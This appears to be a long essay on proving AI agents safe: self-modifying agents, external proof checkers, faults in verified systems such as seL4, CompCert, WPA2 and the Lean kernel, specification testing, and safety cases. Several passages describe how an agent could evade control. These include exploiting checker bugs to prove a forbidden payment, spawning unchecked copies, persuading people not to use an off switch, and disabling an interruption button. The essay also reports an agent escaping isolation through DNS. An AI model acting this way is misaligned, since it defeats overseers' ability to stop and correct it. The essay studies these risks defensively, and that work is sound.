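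*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a method that a computer can carry out in principle. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

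Suppose a long list of programs all print even numbers, but proving this for any one of them takes months. If the reasoner kept pricing each such statement at 50 cents, a trader who noticed the pattern could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect 50 cents in profit. The profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to raise its prices towards $1, even for programs that have not yet been proved to print even numbers.

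Logical inductors also come to trust their own future beliefs. Roughly, if an inductor learned only that it would later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it would give that statement a probability of about 90% or more now. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the inductor expects its future beliefs to be accurate without proving that they are. But the result holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and it applies only to the inductor's own later beliefs. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor's profile from a research training program, describes current work on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific progress and the other represents AI progress.

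*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. For any plan in which a robot rewires itself, there is another in which it only pretends to, then behaves exactly as the rewired robot would have. If outcomes depend only on behavior, both plans are equally good.

That proof requires the agent to make a single choice that fixes its response to every possible situation. An agent that makes one decision at a time can go wrong. Suppose it must choose red or green twice and forgets its first choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent is 90% sure that its other choice is red, its expected payoff is $4.50 for red and $1 for green, so it chooses red. It might then want to rewrite itself to choose green both times. Demski and colleagues exclude such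 cases by assumption, but find the resulting theorem unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself comes almost directly from that assumption. Under the theorem, an agent would also preserve a harmful utility function as readily as a good one.

### One checker for every version

In a more practical design, people choose a specification and place a small proof checker outside the agent. The checker installs new code only if it comes with a proof in $T$ that the code meets the specification, for example that it never writes outside its own folder. The agent then doesn't need to trust its successor's reasoning.

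If the first version meets the specification and $T$ proves only true statements, the second version meets it too, because the checker accepted a proof that it does. The same reasoning covers every later version, however many there are, because each proof uses the same $T$. The argument still assumes that $T$ is sound, but people make that assumption when they install the checker, and no agent has to prove it.

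*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates this on a programming language whose programs can change how the language itself works. A person or a language model proposes a change with a proof, and Lean checks the proof. In one example, a program changes what happens when a number appears where the language expects an operation, so that `(2 3 4)` means 2 × 3 × 4 and gives 24. The proof shows that the change is a *conservative extension*, which adds behavior without altering what already worked, so `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

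Amin's system can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only if another checker one level up approves. An agent may be able to prove that a faster checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, because that only requires comparing the two programs. If it wants a checker with stronger axioms, it would have to show that those axioms prove nothing false, which $T$ generally can't establish because of Löb's theorem. People would have to decide whether to accept the new axioms.

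### Which properties survive this way

Limits on memory, spending and access to tools are good candidates, because software can recognize the events they concern. It is harder to prove that B meets a specification requiring every action to be safe for people, even if someone could write it down. If the only reason to expect B to meet it is that B acts on proofs of safety in $T$, the proof needs the step that Löb's theorem rules out. An external checker can avoid this by examining each of B's actions, as the Airlock does, instead of certifying B in advance.

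The checker also has to control every way of creating a successor. An agent that can rent a server and start a copy there can create a successor that is never checked against the specification. And if the new version is a neural network, it may be feasible to prove properties of the software around the network but not of the network itself. The checker could then require every version to keep the code that responds to an off switch, but it couldn't prove that the network never persuades people not to use the switch.

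Improvement is especially hard to certify. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program can approve all improvements and nothing else. As in Pérez-Acle's proof, a candidate can run the approval program on itself and then behave so that the verdict is wrong. The result still holds if the approval program can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. It also holds if the program only has to find one improvement whenever a list contains any. A cautious checker that rejects some good changes is still possible.

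Moser and colleagues show that an approval program can succeed if it judges a limited number of candidates by their scores on a test of limited length. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, suppose an agent can solve 50 of 100 tested tasks and 5,000 untested ones. Each update enables it to solve one more tested task but leaves it unable to solve two of the untested ones. After 50 updates, the agent passes the whole test but can solve only 5,000 tasks in total, down from 5,050.

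### Tests in place of proofs

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some as parents and has them modify their own code to produce new agents. Agents that are not the best can remain in the archive, because a later improvement may build on them. Using tests makes self-improvement practical for agents based on language models, for which nobody could prove Schmidhuber's inequality.

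Tests provide a much weaker guarantee than a proof, especially when the system tries many candidates. Suppose 100 new agents each fail on 1% of tasks, and each takes 300 independent tests. Each agent has a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of passing every test, so about five will probably pass them all by luck. A system that keeps the agents with perfect records would keep those five, and they would still fail on 1% of tasks.

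A high score may not even identify the best agent to build on. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues find a mismatch between an agent's performance on coding benchmarks and its potential for further self-improvement.

In the *Darwin Godel Machine*, agents cannot modify the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two less restricted systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A revised procedure might relax the criteria for accepting new versions, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers must recheck earlier guarantees after such a change. A specification enforced from outside would still hold, as long as neither the agent nor its revised procedure can alter the checker.

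## What has gone wrong in systems that were proved correct?

Safety proofs for AI agents have almost no track record, but engineers have for years used software and network protocols that were proved correct, and other people have tried hard to break them. Those attempts are the best available evidence of which of the five conditions fail in practice.

### A helicopter under attack

The seL4 microkernel is an operating-system core that controls what memory and devices each program may use. Its developers proved that its code meets its specification and enforces the limits on each program's access. They also proved that the machine code matches the source code, so these guarantees don't depend on the compiler being correct. The proof took about 20 person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts its length at about 480,000 lines.

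DARPA, the US defense research agency, used seL4 in HACMS, a program to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. It first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. The red team found serious weaknesses in all of them and took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out memory errors, and proved that it ignores any message without valid credentials. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

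For the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the onboard computer into two compartments, one for critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera program. They did this on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. It destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but could not leave the compartment or disturb the flight. In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and they also failed, according to an announcement by Gernot (2021) on the seL4 mailing list.

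An attacker with administrator rights in one compartment is in much the same position as an unverified AI agent in a sandbox. Complete mediation held, because the attacker could reach the flight controls only through the kernel. However, the proofs explain only part of this result, because the original quadcopter had almost no security and the researchers also added authentication and better hardware. The rules of the test excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, so that part of the trusted base was not tested. The researchers also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter, but jamming the radio can stop messages from arriving.

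### Random tests of a proved compiler

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy proved correct, allows a cleaner comparison because it was given the same tests as unproved compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

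CompCert also had bugs. In one case, the code it produced treated −1 as greater than 1. This error and five similar ones came from the front end, which prepares the source code for the proved part of the compiler. Nobody had proved the front end correct, so the fault was in the trusted base. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. This was a failure of fidelity, but the next program in the chain rejected the oversized numbers.

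Csmith found no such errors in CompCert's proved middle section, which rearranges code to make it faster, but it found 49 bugs in the same stage of GCC and 75 in that of LLVM. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations. CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC and LLVM, which leaves less room for mistakes, but that alone is unlikely to explain why they found none.

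### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and try to act as one, even if some of them crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, two in specifications, and three in the verification tools. The table gives examples.

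| System | What went wrong | Condition at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chapar | The design assumed a reliable network, but the real one could lose or repeat messages, so clients could read outdated data | Fidelity |
| Verdi | Unproved code erased the old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash could lose data | Trusted base |
| Verdi | A function generated from proved code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind | Implementation gap |
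| IronFleet | The specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once | Adequacy |
| IronFleet | In some circumstances the verification tools accepted incorrect programs | Trusted base |

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines to disable its protection against repeated requests. The program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider the protection part of what they had promised. Whether the specification was adequate therefore depended on what its users expected.

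The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols and found none. Such protocols are hard to get right, and the records of mature unproved systems contain many protocol errors. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no bugs in its connecting layer. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines, but nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layers could make a server crash or hang, even though the systems were designed to keep running.

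### A secure handshake on an insecure network

WPA2 is the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, the two exchange four messages, called a handshake, to confirm that both know a shared secret and to agree on a fresh key. A separate method then encrypts the data using that key and a counter. Researchers had proved both parts secure, and for 14 years nobody found a weakness in the handshake.

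Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which reset the encryption counter to its starting value. The encryption is secure only if no counter value repeats with the same key, so after a reset an attacker could decrypt data and, on some networks, forge it. Every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

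The earlier proofs correctly established that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is, and both remained true during the attack. But the proofs did not model when a device installs the key. They failed on adequacy, because a secret key is not enough to keep the data secret. The encryption method's own proof failed on fidelity, because it assumed a counter that never repeats and the handshake let the counter repeat. Correct proofs about two parts of a system do not prove that the whole is secure unless someone also proves that each part provides what the other assumes. The same would be true of an AI agent's gatekeeper and the tools it controls.

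*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) modeled the handshake, the encryption and their interactions together. Its model was the first detailed enough to reveal the attack, and it supplied the first formal argument that the repaired protocol is secure. The paper came 15 years after the original proof of the handshake. The length of the standard, more than 3,000 pages, helps explain the delay.

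### Neural networks and rounding errors

Researchers have proved that certain image-recognition networks are *robust*, meaning that no change to an image below a set size alters the network's answer. Such proofs usually treat the network as a calculation with exact numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in which the order of operations changes the result. In a common number format, with rounding downwards,

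$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

The format cannot represent $2^{53}+1$, so the computer drops the 1 before subtracting. A neural network adds many numbers, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They took 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small photographs for which a verifier had certified that no slight alteration would change the network's classification, and ran the networks on five common software implementations. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a slight alteration that did change it. Photographs accounted for 66 of the 82. Jia and Rinard deliberately searched near the limits of what the verifier would certify, so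 the figure does not measure how often such errors arise in normal use.

Two conditions failed together. The proof was about an ideal network rather than the one that runs, which is an implementation gap. The trusted base was also faulty, because the verifier rounded its calculations without allowing for the error. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly still proves something about the ideal network rather than the one that runs.

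Proving robustness against slightly larger changes, as a safety margin, doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has shown how large the margin must be. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the numbers instead. If every signal in the network is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, then each exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. Suppose rounding never shifts a result by more than $E$. If

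$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

the nearest multiple of $s_0s_1$ is always the exact answer. With $s_0 = 1/4$ and $s_1 = 1/8$, for instance, exact results are 1/32 apart, so any error smaller than 1/64 disappears. Developers would have to train networks under this restriction, and researchers have studied such training much less than the ordinary kind.

### Software that AI agents wrote and proved

In 2026, AI agents began to produce software proved correct with little human help. Ten of them wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt in April to break it. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not know the code had been proved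 correct, then told it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 automated testing programs for about 19 hours, executing the software 105.8 million times on unusual inputs.

The tests found no memory errors in the proved code but revealed two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. For extremely large requests, a calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved far too little memory. This fault in the trusted base affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which crashed if a file's stated size was impossibly large. The agents had proved nothing about that part. Their theorem about compression was still true, but it did not guarantee that the program could open any file without crashing.

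The clean result for the proved code is impressive, but the theorems may not be the main reason for it. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in unproved programs, so an unproved Lean version might also have passed. A fairer test would compare proved and unproved versions, both written in Lean.

Other projects from 2026 found problems in specifications. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a system that produced machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries and uncovered hundreds of bugs in the process. It used existing test programs as specifications, although they had not been written for that purpose. A theorem based on one may cover only a single sequence of calls to the library, which is much less than the word "verified" suggests. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with machine-checked proofs, but the specification of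 one encryption component did not match the published standard. The reviewers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found defects in specifications, unproved code and the published standards. The paper also warns that a checker proved to reach the right verdict can still print the wrong one.

### False proofs in Lean

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a fault in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Patrick Hulin had found the fault with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to pass off a bad proof. The fault did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources, which uses a tool called comparator.

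Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove anything. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28 and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released the repaired version the same day.

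This second fault did affect the procedure with comparator. The remaining defense was an independent checker, a separately written program that checks the same proof again. The main one, nanoda, did not have the kernel's fault but had an unrelated one, and the false proof exploited both. The nanoda fault had been public for about a week and a repair was available, so only an outdated version accepted the false proof. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's fault because its developers had copied the design of that part from Lean. A second checker therefore helps only if it is up to date and was designed independently of the kernel.

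The fault that Trail of Bits reported in September, which produced the nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, was outside the kernel. One of Lean's text functions gave a different result when compiled than its logical definition required, so a proof that used both results could derive a contradiction. A proof can use compiled results only by adding an axiom that trusts the compiler. This axiom appears when a user lists the axioms a proof depends on, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. The developers fixed the memory error behind the fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

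### What more proof can repair

Most of these faults were at the edges of the proved part, where it met a network, a file, a processor or another protocol. Further proofs can extend the proved part past some of these edges, which shrinks the trusted base and narrows the implementation gap. Leroy extended CompCert's proof to more of the front end after Csmith found faults there, and the seL4 team's proof about machine code removed the need to trust a compiler.

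Fidelity concerns the world, and adequacy concerns what people want from the system. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that in open, changing systems nobody can generally certify that either condition holds. Cremers and colleagues could add the missing interactions to their model of WPA2 because an attack had already shown which ones mattered. A more detailed model makes further omissions less likely, but no proof can establish that nothing is missing.

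### When an AI system looks for the faults

An honest mathematician would probably never have encountered the kernel fault behind the Collatz disproof, because Lean's ordinary input software would have rejected the faulty definition. The fault could be reached only by sending definitions directly to the kernel. A fault that honest users rarely encounter matters little to them, but an attacker can seek it out. AI models helped find the runtime fault in April, the fault that Trail of Bits reported, and the first kernel fault. An AI model also helped produce the Collatz disproof.

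A deliberate search for faults also weakens the case for using two checkers. If the checkers have rare and unrelated faults, a proof written in good faith will almost never trigger both. But an attacker who knows the faults can write a proof that does, as the Collatz disproof did. The nanoda fault had become public just before the disproof. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the fault.

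This matters most for designs such as the Airlock, where the agent supplies the proofs. A mistake in one rule of a contract exposes whatever that rule protects, but a checker that accepts a contradiction exposes everything, because the agent can then prove any statement, including that a forbidden payment obeys the rules.

Defenders can use the same AI models, and Lean's developers repaired the kernel within hours after someone reported the problem. But an agent that found such a fault while looking for a way around its rules would have no reason to report it, and a later repair would not reverse a payment that had already gone through.

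Better attackers also make old test results less informative. The proofs about seL4 hold no matter how skilled the attacker is, as long as their assumptions are true. For the unverified software, the red team's failure to break in is evidence only about attackers of similar skill who have six weeks to try.

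## How can a proposed design be checked against the guarantee it claims?

People found several faults in proved systems only after they had begun to rely on those systems. Reviewers can look for such faults while a design is still a proposal, but they need several methods, because checking a proof does not reveal a weak specification and testing a program does not reveal a gap in a proof.

### Checking the theorem

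Proofs about agents are usually written for human readers, who can miss a gap. Translating a proof into a formal language exposes these gaps and forces researchers to state each assumption. Moon and Varshney did this in Dafny for their theorem about agent frameworks, and Ciliberto and colleagues did it in Lean for the Airlock. The theorems themselves don't establish complete mediation or adequacy.

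A second checker, written separately, protects against faults in the first, although the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture relied on faults in two checkers. Both checkers would also accept a theorem whose assumptions can never all be true. For example, "Every agent that is both on and off at once is safe" has a valid proof, because there are no such agents. Reviewers can test for this by asking for one realistic system that meets all the assumptions. Nayebi's proof that a corrigible agent benefits people over several rounds barely passes this test, because only an agent that performs perfectly in every situation meets the proof's condition on task value.

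### Can the specification reject a bad system?

A specification is useless if every system satisfies it. Suppose a hospital's medicine cabinet must obey the rule "every dose in the log has a doctor's signature". A cabinet that logs nothing obeys this rule because its log contains no doses. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*, and a *vacuity test* looks for such statements.

In a *mutation test*, reviewers break the system on purpose and check whether the specification rejects the result. The hospital's rule rejects a cabinet that logs unsigned doses but accepts one that reuses yesterday's signature for today's dose, so the rule should require a new signature for each dose. In one such test, Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification.

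Moon and Varshney's software uses AI models to write specifications and includes both kinds of test. Each specification must pass three gates before the final verification.

| Gate | What the software does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Has Dafny read the specification and check its types | No errors within 30 seconds |
| Vacuity | Reduces the invariant to a check that the data are well formed, and empties the supporting proofs | Verification fails |
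| Discrimination | Has an AI model insert a plausible modeling error into the proof file | Verification fails |

The vacuity and discrimination gates require verification to fail when the proof is empty or faulty, because a specification that still passes is too weak. The AI model that writes the safety property also normally cannot see the program's code, so it cannot simply describe what the program does. Moon and Varshney ran the process four times on two agent programs and compared results with and without this restriction. Every path through the programs passed all three gates, and Dafny completed every final proof.

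One of the safety rules was nevertheless empty. The template for the rules had no entry for the main effects of the second program, which retrieves documents, and when the AI model could see the code, it left the closest matching entry blank. The rule therefore applied to a list that was always empty, like the hospital's log, so it was true but protected nothing. The gates did not catch this because they don't test whether each safety rule has anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney propose an additional check, which for the medicine cabinet would require at least one possible run in which the log contains a dose.

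Four runs are too few to show how often this happens. Mutation tests also cover only the mistakes that a person thinks of or an AI model generates.

### Searching small worlds for counterexamples

Researchers can also try to refute a general claim by finding one example of a world, small enough to analyze completely, where an agent meets every stated condition and still misbehaves. In the file-deletion game, the best agent bypasses its off switch half the time, even though the human is rational and shares the agent's payoff. This refuted the idea that those two conditions are enough to make an agent defer.

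In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple environments for testing learning agents. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In one, the agent may be stopped on its way to a goal, but it can first visit a button that disables the interruption. Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, each step subtracts 1 point and the direct route takes 6 steps. If people stop the agent half the time, leaving it with nothing, the direct route is worth $0.5 \times 44 = 22$ points on average. A detour to the button that takes 6 more steps is worth $50 - 12 = 38$, so the agent earns more on average by disabling the interruption, even though this counts as a failure under the hidden score. Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent learning agents, and neither solved all the environments satisfactorily.

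A learning agent that behaves well in such a test may have failed to discover the harmful plan. Holtman therefore simulated an agent that needs no learning, because it predicts the future by running a copy of its toy universe. In the car factory, once a round of lobbying could delay the button press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button during the 25-step lifetime. All the simulations in the paper take less than two seconds on one processor core, so a researcher can quickly try many variants of a design.

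Holtman developed the simulator and the proofs together, using the results of each to guide the other. In the simulator's first version, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs, which a reader could have mistaken for successful lobbying.

More recent studies also use small worlds to train agents, as Thornley and colleagues did with their grids. If an exhaustive search of a small world finds no counterexample, that proves there are none in that world. The design may still fail in a larger world, so extending the result requires a separate argument.

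### Reading incentives from a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows what an agent decides, what its decision affects and what it is trying to maximize. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues give rules for reading an agent's incentives from such a diagram, without knowing any probabilities or payoffs. For an agent with a shutdown button, the arrows might be

$$A \to B \to S \to W \to U, \qquad P \to S, \qquad A \to W.$$

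Here $A$ is the agent's choice, $B$ is whether the button works, $P$ is whether people press it, $S$ is whether the agent shuts down, $W$ is the work it completes and $U$ is its utility. An agent can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its choice, through that thing, to its utility. A path from $A$ to $U$ passes through $B$, so the agent may have a reason to disable the button. No path from $A$ passes through $P$. But if the agent can talk to people, the diagram needs an arrow from $A$ to $P$, and the agent may have a reason to talk them out of pressing the button.

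In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has no such incentive if there is no such path, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. When there is a path, some probabilities and payoffs would create the incentive, but the real ones may not. In Holtman's factory, the path was still there, but the agent stopped lobbying when a step earned the same reward before and after the press.

Designers can also use the diagram to fix a design. Suppose they score the agent on the work it would have completed if nobody had pressed the button. Utility then no longer depends on $S$, so no path runs through $B$, and the agent has no reason to disable the button. It also has no reason to repair a loose wire, a weakness this design shares with utility indifference. Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for clicks. Because readers' opinions affect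 clicks, the system has an incentive to change those opinions. The incentive disappears if the reward depends on the clicks predicted from readers' original opinions.

Every missing arrow is an assumption about the world, so a designer who forgets that the agent can talk to people will miss its incentive to persuade them. The method covers only incentives, so it would not reveal accidental side effects such as the closed visitors' gallery.

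### Testing the system that somebody built

A clean test record bounds the failure rate under the assumptions in the first section. Moon and Varshney mention two newer methods that calculate such bounds for language models. BEAVER bounds how often a model's outputs satisfy a rule, such as not revealing personal information. C³LLM estimates risk over whole conversations and finds failures that tests of single messages miss. These bounds apply to a specified distribution of inputs, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses the inputs.

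Adversarial testing covers some of those attacks. OpenAI continually has groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its isolated research environment, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These tests can reveal faults but can't prove there are none, because the models may miss a way out.

A runtime monitor can watch what the agent does. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study, monitoring reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%, which means that about a third of them still happened. A monitor can also watch for signs that the assumptions behind a proof no longer hold. In the battery example, the world model gives a probability of at most one in a million that the other suppliers exceed 75 megawatts in any quarter-hour. A day has 96 quarter-hours, so the chance of seeing this even once in a day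 is at most

$$96 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

If the monitor records 76 megawatts, the engineers should suspect the model rather than bad luck, and leave the battery idle until they have checked the model. They can do this before the cable ever overloads. Leaving the battery idle is safe as long as the other suppliers stay below 100 megawatts, which is a much weaker assumption.

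Detection and shutdown must also be fast enough. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's isolation of an agent in training failed when the agent used a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. An agent making one payment per second could have made 9,000 payments in that time. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output from its most advanced research models also stops if the control itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect and investigate a problem before someone gives the order.

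### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and states the evidence and assumptions behind each. A proof can support the claim that a design meets its specification under certain assumptions, but the case needs other evidence that those assumptions are true. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to write safety cases, and to consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

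Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for an example case. One is that two claims about what a model cannot do rely on the same testing method, so a flaw in that method could undermine both. Another is that continued use of AI agents may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways. The paper leaves this one open and concludes that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it.

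AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, but concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

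OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the safeguards that would support such an argument. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before employees can use the model, and again before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on classifiers that block dangerous requests and on monitoring. An argument that was convincing for a model in research therefore doesn't carry over to the same model once employees use it. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from tests and monitoring, so it could support a claim that the risk is acceptable, but not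 that failure is impossible.

A company that reviews its own case also has an interest in the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

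*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda developed with help from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It separates verification, or checking whether a system works as specified, from deciding what the system is for. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to verify oversight that developers have delegated to AI systems. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so companies also need stronger reasons to use them.

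### Auditing a purchasing agent

Suppose a school gives an AI agent a budget of 10,000 euros a month for supplies, and the vendor claims that the agent can never overspend. A small program, the guard, keeps a ledger of orders. If the ledger total is $r$ and the agent requests an order costing $a$, the guard checks that

$$r + a \le 10{,}000.$$

If so, it adds $a$ to the ledger and sends the order; otherwise, it refuses. The vendor has a computer-checked proof that the ledger total never exceeds 10,000 euros. An auditor wants to know whether the school's spending is also guaranteed to stay within that limit.

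To test adequacy, the auditor invents badly designed purchasing systems and asks whether the proved rule would reject them.

| Badly designed system | Does the rule reject it? |
|---|---|
| Places and records 20 orders of 600 euros | Yes, because the total is 12,000 euros |
| Signs a one-year contract for 900 euros a month and records one month | No |
| Deletes an order from the ledger when it requests a refund, then spends the money again | No |
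| Never writes anything in the ledger | No |

The rule must therefore also require the guard to record every order in full before sending it, and forbid it to delete an entry until the refund has arrived. The auditor should also ask to see a run in which the ledger reaches exactly 10,000 euros and the guard refuses one more euro, which shows that the situation the rule covers can occur. If the school's accountant agrees with the verdict on every example, that is good evidence that the rule is adequate, but the list may omit some ways to overspend.

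Fidelity requires that actual charges never exceed what the ledger records, even if a supplier adds a delivery fee. If the auditor compares 3,000 past charges with the ledger and finds none that was too high, the rate of excessive charges is at most about 0.1%, under the same assumptions as for 3,000 clean tests. At 200 orders a month, the chance of at least one excessive charge in a month could still be as high as $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. A better safeguard is a payment company that declines any charge above the recorded amount. The contract with that company and a series of tests with deliberate overcharges would be evidence that it enforces this limit, though nobody has proved that it always will. A monitor could also compare the bank statement with the ledger every day and freeze purchases if the two differ.

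To check complete mediation, the auditor starts with an influence diagram. If the agent's score depends on the supplies delivered, the diagram has a path from the agent's choice, through any unofficial way of ordering, to its score, so the agent may have a reason to look for an unofficial way. It might use a card number saved on a supplier's website, order by email on the school's account or persuade a teacher to buy something and claim the money back. The auditor needs a full list of the agent's passwords and network connections, and a report from skilled attackers, including AI agents, who tried to spend money without going through the guard. Even if they failed, another route might exist. If the agent may write to teachers freely, the vendor can't prove that it will never persuade one to make a purchase.

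To check the trusted base, the auditor can list the axioms that the proof uses and recheck the proof with an up-to-date, independently designed checker. If this checker and the original both accept the proof and the list contains no unexpected axioms, the proof is unlikely to be faulty. The compiler, operating system and hardware remain unproved unless the vendor has chosen verified ones.

The implementation gap appears where the installed guard does something the proof leaves out. In the proof, an order either happens or doesn't, but in practice the network may fail after a supplier receives an order and before the guard receives the reply. If the guard then resends the order, the school may pay twice for one entry in the ledger. The auditor can generate a million sequences of requests, including lost replies and orders placed just before midnight at the end of the month, and compare the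 installed guard with the model in the proof. A million matching results would be strong evidence that the two agree on similar sequences, but would not cover every possible fault. The auditor must also confirm that nothing can alter an order between the check and the moment the guard sends it. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that such a change would break the guarantee even if the checker were sound.

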